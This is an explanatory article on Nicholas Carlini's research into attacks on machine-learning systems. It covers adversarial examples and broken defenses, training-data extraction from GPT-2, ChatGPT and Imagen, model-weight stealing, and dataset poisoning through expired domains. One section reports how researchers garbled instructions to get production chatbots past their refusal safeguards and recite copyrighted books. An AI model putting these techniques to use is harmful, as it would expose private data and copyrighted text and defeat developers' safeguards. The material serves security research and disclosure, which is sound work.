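# Nicholas Carlini and the attacks specific to machine-learning systems

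## Adversarial examples and the defenses that failed, 2013 to 2024

Nicholas Carlini is a computer-security researcher who develops attacks on machine-learning systems. His home page lists a bachelor's degree (2013) and a doctorate (2018) from the University of California, Berkeley, where the security researcher David Wagner advised him. He then worked at Google Brain, which Google later merged into DeepMind, and in March 2025 moved to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he left because DeepMind's leadership had made security research steadily harder to publish. He initially committed to Anthropic for only a year, but *Nicholas Carlini*, a profile on the website of the research-training program MATS, still listed him there in 2026.

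Carlini's papers, most of them coauthored, describe four kinds of attack on learned models. An attacker can fool a model with a doctored input, extract examples from its training data, poison that data before training starts, or steal the model's internal numbers by querying it. Attacks with doctored inputs came first, and in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) counted more than 30 published defenses against them that he had broken. He estimated that the work had taken nearly a quarter of his life.

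### Training a model and attacking one

An image classifier is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns pixel values into one raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. A last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers used in the arithmetic, determine which scores a given image produces.

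Training sets the model's weights, which start at random values. The loss is a number that is large when the model mislabels a training image and small when it labels the image correctly. In gradient descent, the training program uses calculus to compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction and repeats the process many thousands of times.

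In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." An attacker can use the same gradient computation as training on a finished model. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels slightly to increase the loss.

Whether an attack counts as breaking a defense depends on the threat model, a statement of which attacker the defense is supposed to stop. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to produce any wrong label or a particular one. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" (the attacker has the weights) to "black-box" (the attacker can only send inputs and see answers). For images, the usual limit on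 capability is a max-norm bound, a cap on how much any single pixel value may change. A typical cap is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely face such a limit. They argue that a model that fails under this narrow condition will almost certainly fail under looser ones, and that without a precise condition nobody can show a claim of robustness to be false.

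### Small changes that add up

In 2013 two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, showed that neural networks have adversarial examples: inputs very close to ordinary ones that the model nevertheless gets wrong. Carlini's stock illustration is a photograph of a tabby cat, which a good classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the same classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence. (Attacks on simpler classifiers are older and go back to at least 2004.)

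Szegedy's group suspected that the networks were so nonlinear that they had blind spots between the training images. Other researchers soon proposed nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Linearity would be enough to make them vulnerable because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a linear function's output.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a total above zero means "cat" and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three color channels has 3,072 inputs. Shifting each input by 8/255, about 0.031, upward where the weight is negative and downward where it is positive, lowers the total by only about 0.0003 per input. Together, the shifts lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, so an image of a cat that scored 0.5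 now scores −0.46. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.017, which is why ordinary noise does so little harm. More pixels make the problem worse, because the total shift grows with their number while the change to each one stays the same size.

Real networks are not linear, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the logit of the wrong label rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. This fits the linear explanation but does not quite prove it, because the attack itself had chosen the line.

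### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The same paper set out the attack that made Carlini's name. It treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants, find the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\text{minimize}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad \text{with every pixel of } x+\delta \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

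$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the new image and the old one, so minimizing it keeps the change small. The second term measures how far the attack is from success. $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for label $i$, and $f$ takes the highest logit among all the other labels and subtracts the logit of the attacker's target label. When this difference is negative, the model assigns the target label and the attack has worked. The floor at $-\kappa$ stops the search from making the mistake ever more confident. A higher $\kappa$ gives a more confident mistake, which is useful if the attacker wants the image to fool other models too. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If $c$ is too small, the image barely changes, and if it is too large, distance has almost no effect on the search,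 so the attack looks for a good value by binary search.

Most of the attack's improvement came from using logits instead of probabilities. When a model classifies an image as a cat with high confidence, the probability of guacamole is practically zero and barely changes with the pixels, so its gradient is almost zero. Near the decision boundary, the gradient suddenly becomes much larger. For one probability-based objective, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, which is roughly half a million times larger. No single value of $c$ suits both points. Logits change at a fairly steady rate between them. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives, and the worst was the cross-entropy loss used in training, which had been the most common choice in earlier work.

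The attack found an adversarial example for every image tested from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) and ImageNet (large photographs). On ImageNet, the max-norm version could produce any label the attacker chose by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value.

Their test case was defensive distillation, a defense that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method trains a network twice, the second time on the probabilities that the first network produced. In both rounds the softmax divides the logits by a constant, typically 100, so the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger than normal to give confident answers. The defender removes the division after training. A gap between two logits that would normally be 5 is then 500, and $e^{-500}$ is too small for a 32-bit number to hold. The smaller probability and its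 gradient both round to zero, so an attack that follows this gradient can't make progress.

Defensive distillation does not remove adversarial examples. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner shrank the inputs to the softmax, which distillation had enlarged, and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The attack then produced the wrong label they wanted on 96.4% of digits while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The attack on logits does not depend on the softmax, and it succeeded every time. For this attack, distillation raised the average distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its adversarial example from 0.33 to 0.60, still too small a change to see.

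Six years later, in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) thought the paper's main idea, testing defenses with plain gradient descent, had been right. Hand-built heuristics were popular in 2016, but they are very hard to adapt to a defended model. He criticized the paper's attack as slow and made of too many components, each worth about 5%. He considers a successor, projected gradient descent (PGD), better because it is simpler. PGD repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and clips the result back inside the permitted bound. The paper also contained two wrong equations, ignored older literature that he admits he had not read, and never mentioned that a real attacker may be free to change an input as much as they like. The first conference to receive it rejected it, with reviewers finding "no real insights". By 2022 it was the sixth most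 cited paper ever to appear at a computer-security conference, which Carlini attributes mostly to luck.

### Why the defenses kept failing

Distillation was the first of many defenses that Carlini attacked. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attacked detectors, which try only to spot a doctored image and reject it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) covered defenses from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) covered thirteen newer ones from three leading conferences. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) attacked Sabre, a defense published at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference.

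| Attackers | Defenses | Tested | Broken | Why they had looked strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Detectors, 2017 | 10 | 10 (two still helped somewhat on simple images) | Earlier tests used attacks not aimed at the detector |
| Athalye and colleagues | ICLR 2018 | 9 | 7 (six fully, one partly) | Masked gradients |
| Tramèr and colleagues | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers, 2018–2020 | 13 | 13 | Attacks poorly fitted to the defense |
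| Carlini | Sabre, IEEE S&P 2024 | 1 | 1 (one changed line) | A bug in the test code |

The ICLR row gives the most informative failure rate, because Athalye and colleagues included every paper at the conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They excluded two defenses that had proofs.

The detectors show the basic mistake, which was to test a defense only against attackers who didn't know about it. One detector added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a classifier of the ten digits and trained it on doctored images. It caught 98.5% of attacks by people unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then ran their attack on the eleven-label network itself, aiming for a wrong digit, and succeeded every time, with images only 10% further from the originals than they needed without the defense. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defense is called an adaptive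 attack. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a test without one is "of very limited utility". Security engineers have followed a similar rule since 1883, Kerckhoffs' principle, which says to assume that the enemy knows how the system works.

Distillation had produced masked gradients by accident. With masked gradients, adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them. Athalye and colleagues found several ways a defense can cause this. It may round the pixel values, and since a rounded value stays constant and then jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It may change the image at random, so each gradient the attacker computes is partly noise. Or it may pass the image through so many rounds of processing that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

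Each of these has a remedy. The attacker handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. To get past rounding, the attacker runs the defense unchanged to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as though the rounding step had not altered the image. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), gives a slightly wrong gradient that is still good enough over many steps. The attacker can often handle very deep processing by rewriting the problem in other variables, which removes the part that causes trouble. Testers can also detect masking without knowing its cause. The gradient is misleading if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, or if unlimited changes to the image still fail to fool the model.

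Adversarial training was the better of the two ICLR defenses that did not rely on masking. For each training image, the program searches for the most damaging change within the allowed bound, then adjusts the model's weights to classify the altered image correctly. Athalye and colleagues could reduce one such model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 47% at the 8/255 bound.

By 2020 nearly every defense paper included an adaptive attack of some kind, but this did not help much. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses, including k-Winners-Take-All, which masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network passes on only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which values survive and make the output jump. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 50% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues plotted how the loss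 varied around an image and saw flat steps with sudden drops between them. They smoothed the steps into a slope by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points, then followed the averaged gradient. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the network less robust.

All of these attacks used known tools, and the search is automatic, but a person has to choose what to search for. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". That conclusion may or may not hold when the defended system is a language model.

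### Sabre and the solid-grey image

Sabre's evaluation contained a more basic error. The defense cleans up an image before classifying it, and the test code wrapped this cleaning step in BPDA, which replaced the step's usable gradient with a worse one. When Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

The authors then added a rounding step that their paper had not described. The gradient of its supposedly smooth version had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so following it led an attacker away from adversarial examples. This time Carlini fixed the attack with a BPDA wrapper. His success rate was 100% on CIFAR-10 but only 21% on MNIST, where the step turned every pixel pure black or pure white. An earlier attack had succeeded 13% of the time against digits rounded to black and white without Sabre. A third release rounded in a different place,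 and Carlini disabled that line during the attack. In a fourth, following the gradient raised accuracy to 100%, so he negated the step size and accuracy fell to 4%.

Carlini complained that the reviewers needed none of this to spot the error. The paper reported more than 60% robust accuracy on MNIST at a max-norm bound of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Every pixel of every digit is within 0.5 of mid-grey (0.5), so an attacker may turn every image in the dataset into the same grey square. The model then has no information about the original digit. If the ten digits were equally common, any answer would be right one time in ten, so no model could exceed 10% robust accuracy, however it was trained. The MNIST test set has slightly more ones than other digits, which raises the limit to about 11%. Carlini and colleagues had published this check in their 2019 guide.

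The paper also reported 83% accuracy on a speech dataset with no attack and 94% under attack. Its authors replied that their defense removes noise and so improves accuracy. But an attacker could then lower accuracy more by leaving the inputs alone than by using the paper's attacks, which shows how weak those attacks were.

### The best results

Carlini's 2024 talk also covered the field's best papers. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests defenses with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, progress up to 2020 had looked roughly linear, and Carlini said that one could have drawn a line to about 90% by 2024. Instead, he told the audience, "we plateaued," after some nine thousand papers. Accuracy under attack rose 19 points in two years, from 47% in 2018 (measured with a different attack) to 65.87% for a 2020 model that *Auto-ART* (2026) lists,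 but only eight more points over the next four years.

The top entry on the CIFAR-10 list in 2026 is still a model from 2024, with 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% without. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June, and *VanillaBench* (2026), published in July, counted 98 models on the list, none newer than 2024. The lack of newer models may be partly due to lost interest, since many researchers had moved on to language models by then. But adversarial training also has limits. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the method scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and protects only against the kind of change used in training.

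Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the leading model, doubt that anyone can reach 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) projected that bigger models and more data would bring slow gains up to a ceiling near 90%. From a small test on the images that fooled their best model, they estimated that people would level off near 90% too, because an attack within this bound sometimes changes a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. The model is 26 points short of 100% but, by that estimate, only about 16 points short of people. They consider it impractical to close much of that smaller gap by scale alone.

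A modified version of the same model ranks second on the leaderboard. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have ranked first, but a further attack using BPDA, the technique from 2018, reduced it to 73.10%.

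## Recovering training data and model weights through queries, 2020 to 2026

An attacker can also use queries to extract information from a model. A model's answers depend on its weights, which depend on its training data, so the answers can reveal some of both. Carlini and his coauthors have used queries to recover personal details and photographs from training data, as well as one layer of a commercial language model.

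### Why a language model can leak its training text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. To write text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The training loss for a document of $n$ tokens is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the document's $i$-th token after reading the ones before it. The loss would be zero for a model that gave each of those tokens probability 1, which is to say a model that could recite the document. So training pushes toward memorization. What holds it back is that the model is too small to store everything and sees most documents only a few times.

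*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) tested an assumption many researchers held at the time, that large language models leaked very little of their training data. These researchers associated memorization with overfitting, which means doing much better on training data than on new data, and large language models barely overfit. GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, had a training loss only about 10% below its loss on unseen text. Because that figure is an average, it could hide exceptions, so Carlini and his colleagues looked for individual passages on which GPT-2's loss was far lower than expected.

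### Extracting text from GPT-2

The attack started by using GPT-2 to generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, in three equal batches. The first batch started from an empty prompt. The second used more random sampling for the early tokens to increase variety. The third started each sample with five to ten tokens from a web page, which worked best.

The next step was to guess which samples were memorized. The obvious score is perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds a text:

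$$\mathcal{P}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big).$$

Low perplexity means the model gave each token a high probability. Ranking by perplexity alone worked badly. Of 100 highly ranked samples inspected from each of the first two batches, only nine in the first and three in the second were memorized. Much of the rest was easily predicted text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated over and over. A model can continue a count without having stored any particular page, so high probability doesn't prove that it memorized the text.

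The attacker therefore needs a second measure of how predictable the text is, one that doesn't depend on the training data. The file compressor zlib can provide it. It shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies and by giving common characters shorter codes. A thousand characters of "I love you" repeated shrink to a few dozen bytes. A list of consecutive numbers also shrinks a good deal, because it uses so few different characters, but a long random identifier shrinks much less. If GPT-2 predicts that identifier as easily as it predicts the list of numbers, the identifier was probably in its training data. Carlini and colleagues divided the logarithm of the perplexity by the compressed size and looked at the samples with the lowest ratios. In the web-prompted batch, 67 of the 100 samples they inspected were memorized.

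They tried six scores on each of the three batches and inspected 100 samples for each combination, 1,800 in all. They searched the web for matching text, and OpenAI then checked the candidates against the training data and confirmed 604 distinct memorized passages. That is 0.1% of the 600,000 samples, but nobody checked the other 598,200, so the true number is probably much higher.

Forty-six of the passages recovered from GPT-2 named people outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, which in half the cases belonged to private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, street address, email address, phone number and fax number. The harm was limited because GPT-2's training data was already public, but the same method would work on a model trained on private email.

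Model size and repetition in the training data both affected how much GPT-2 reproduced. One training document contained many web links, some repeated dozens of times. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link in the test that occurred at least 33 times. The smallest version, with about a twelfth as many weights, reproduced none from the same prompt.

### Images and ChatGPT

Carlini worked on two further extraction papers in 2023. The first, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, concerned models that make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Different noise should lead to different pictures, even for the same caption. If many attempts come out almost identical, the model has probably stored that picture. The researchers tested Imagen, an unreleased text-to-image model with 2 billion weights. They took the 1,000 captions most often duplicated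 in its training data, generated 500 images for each, and searched for clusters of near-copies that matched a training image. They found 23 memorized images, a rate of 2.3%, which was much higher than the rate for Stable Diffusion, then the best publicly available model of the kind. The 2.3% rate can't be applied to Imagen's training data in general because the researchers tested only the most duplicated captions.

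The GPT-2 attack had relied on slow checking by hand. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated the checking in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They combined four public training sets into nine terabytes of text and indexed it for fast searching. They counted an output as extracted only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text in the collection. They chose 50 because they had found that newly written news articles, apart from quotations, shared at most 25 consecutive tokens with older web text, and they doubled that number to be safe.

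By this test, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) at first appeared to reveal very little training data. Of the tokens it produced, 0.02% belonged to a match, compared with 0.85% for a sibling model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. The earlier kind of prompt recovered little because a chat model answers its user instead of continuing the text it is given.

The new attack made ChatGPT repeat itself at length. After a while, the model often dropped both the repetition and its chat style and produced something like raw web text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The attack increased the rate at which ChatGPT emitted training data 150-fold, which implies that training data made up about 3% of all tokens. Of the outputs the researchers tested for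 personal information, 16.9% contained some from the training data.

The researchers could only speculate about why the attack worked. In another model, Llama 7B, long repetition produced internal values much like those at the start of a new document, where a model ignores all the text that came before. The same thing may have happened in ChatGPT.

The researchers then took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to continue. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them, while the sibling model completed 75%. Conversation training had therefore hidden the memorized text without removing it, and an ordinary memorization test would have missed most of it. The attack did not work on the other production models the researchers tried. They told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

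### Whole books

Later researchers recovered far longer texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. Such probabilities are normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only $0.9^{50}\approx0.5\%$ of the time. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%.

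Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. By this measure it had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but less than 1% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book. Only about 0.6% of random passages from the book collection were extractable from the same model, so a low average is a poor guide to how much of any one book a model has memorized.

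Commercial models have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get past them. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Two of the four models complied at once. For the other two, the researchers garbled the instruction in random ways until one version got through. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. These are the results for the same Harry Potter book:

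| Model | Garbled instruction needed | Share of book recovered | Cost of continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Each model ran with different settings, so the table does not rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it is unclear how much more of the book it had memorized. Most of the other books yielded far less, usually under 10%. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and extracted nothing from any of them.

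### What counts as memorized

Serious disputes about whether a model has memorized a text concern short matches, not recited chapters. For *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three large models (trained them a little further) to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced parts of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The paper reports that up to 85–90% of a book could be recovered.

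Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure. The researchers generated 100 passages for each excerpt, or about 100 times as much text as the book contains. They counted a word of the book as recovered if it fell in any matching run of five words, even a common phrase like "at the end of the". The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries, which often shared phrases with the book. The researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but Cooper thinks text could still leak through in subtler ways. Cooper accepts that the models also produced some unbroken runs of hundreds of words, and that these are real extraction.

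Cooper helped design the rival measures in both book studies and so has a stake in this, but the objection is sound. With that much generated text, some five-word matches will occur by chance, and the paper has no control experiment to show how many. Running the same procedure on a book published after the models were trained would provide one.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters to control for text that a model can predict without having seen it. They prompted OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, to continue Wikipedia passages by 10 tokens. The model reproduced unseen passages about 24% as often as passages from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability.

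Other researchers go further and doubt that verbatim output is good evidence of memorization at all, since models sometimes produce text that never appeared word for word in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the comparison with unseen text solves this problem, because it shows how high a probability predictability alone can produce. The comparison also separates whether a model has memorized a passage from whether users can extract it, which people often treat as the same question. For 50-token passages from books, Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities could be as low as $10^{-27}$ and still be too high to explain without memorization, though no one could ever sample a passage that unlikely. Such memorization matters if a court asks whether the weights contain a copy of a book, but hardly at all if the concern is what users can extract.

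### Recovering the weights of small networks

Model stealing aims at the weights themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated a network rather like a cipher whose key an attacker wants. Attacks of this type rely on a common component, the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With a single hidden layer, the network computes

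$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Along any straight line through the space of inputs, the output is piecewise linear, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. When neuron $j$ switches on, the gradient changes by exactly $a_jw_j$. An attacker can estimate the gradient on each side of the kink from pairs of very similar queries, and the difference between the two gradients gives the neuron's weights up to a scale factor. Earlier attacks had stolen networks with a single hidden layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov were among the first to extend the idea to deeper networks, working layer by layer from the input.

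None of this applies to a large language model. Its inputs are tokens, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount. It also contains components other than ReLUs, is orders of magnitude larger, and has an interface that returns rounded answers. Work on smaller networks continues with *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), which covers the case where the attacker doesn't know the network's layout in advance.

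### Stealing the last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) started from the output instead. A language model's last step multiplies a hidden vector $g$, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, by a fixed matrix $W$ to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger, about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4, but the logits can vary in at most as many independent directions as there are numbers in $g$.

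Take a model with five output words and a hidden size of two:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose one prompt produces the hidden vector (1, 2) and another produces (3, 1). The attacker sees only the logits, (1, 2, 3, 0, 3) and (3, 1, 4, 5, −1). A third prompt, with hidden vector (1, −3), gives the logits (1, −3, −2, 5, −7), which equal the second logit vector minus twice the first. Every further logit vector will also be a combination of the first two, so a matrix of all the logit vectors the attacker collects will have rank two, which is the hidden size.

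The first two answers also reveal most of what there is to know about $W$. Side by side, they form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\0&5\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}=W\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row is the sum of the first two in the left-hand matrix, as it is in $W$, and all such relations between words are preserved. The attacker lacks the small matrix on the right. A model with the left-hand matrix as its last layer, and hidden vectors adjusted to match, would give exactly the same answers. This is what recovering a layer "up to a linear transformation" means.

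With real models, rounding errors make every answer slightly independent of the others, so the attacker computes the stacked matrix's singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The method was off by at most one on average for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small it found 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

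Commercial interfaces did not return all the logits. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the top five tokens only, but it also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's own first choice, $R$. If $y$ is a returned log probability and $z$ a logit, then

$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B,$$

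because the softmax subtracts the same amount from both. Repeating this with other tokens gives every logit relative to $R$.

With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
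| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. The hidden size is a clue to a model's total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the extracted layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, because those are not linear.

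OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense the researchers had proposed was to forbid queries that both use a bias and ask for log probabilities, a combination that makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding log probabilities does not stop the attack completely, because an attacker can adjust the biases until a different token comes out on top and work out the logits from that. The best version of this method needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log probabilities are available. Removing the bias option would defeat every attack in the paper, but developers also use that option to control what a model writes.

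## Poisoning datasets collected from the web, 2023 to 2026

In data poisoning, an attacker plants data that developers will later train on, so that the finished model misbehaves. Carlini did not always think this was a real problem. Researchers used to train on small datasets such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the US government had collected around 1990. In *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), an interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, he joked that officials would hardly have planted bad digits to sabotage classifiers built twenty years later. Developers then began to train on whatever they could scrape from the internet, where anyone can publish.

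The simplest attack takes no skill. In Carlini's words, "you repeat the thing enough times that it becomes true." His example is a person who uploads many photos of their own face, each with a caption saying that the person is the president of the United States. A model trained on the photos may then identify that face as the president's.

Before 2023, researchers had published hundreds of papers on what bad data in a training set does to a model, but they took for granted that an attacker could put it there. In a 2023 talk, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini counted about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning and almost no "real" attacks. In a Latent Space interview, *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, he explained that researchers, himself included, had long assumed unrealistic attackers because there were no widely used systems to attack. Once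 such systems existed, his group checked each new one against a list of about ten possible attacks. Usually none applied, but poisoning did apply to image datasets that maintainers distribute as lists of web addresses.

### Buying expired domains

LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption. Datasets like this leave out the images because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns, so each user downloads them from the original websites. Website owners rent their domain names, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new image with the old caption.

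Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten datasets with this weakness:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Minimum share $1,000 would buy | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Already had them |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Already had them |
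| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after disclosure |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after disclosure |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after disclosure |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | No |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after disclosure |
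| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added after disclosure |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added after disclosure |

Some domains host many images and cost little, so at 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 images. Older datasets contain more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some domains to expire before release.

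The attack only works on people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domain. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it fetched at least 90% of the listed images on their domains. They still saw more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

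The researchers did not poison any of the datasets. Their server returned a "not found" error for every image request, and they put a page on each domain explaining the study and offering to return the domain to its previous owner. They also looked for signs that someone else had already used the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M they found one domain whose owner and images had both changed, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand LAION-400M domains.

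An attacker who controls 40,000 images may have enough to poison a model that learns to match images with captions. Carlini and Terzis attacked such models in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), and their work suggested that 0.01% of the training data was often enough, or 300 images in a dataset of 3 million. But they assumed that the attacker could also write the captions. The new owner of an expired domain can't change the captions, and has to look for addresses whose existing captions suit the attack.

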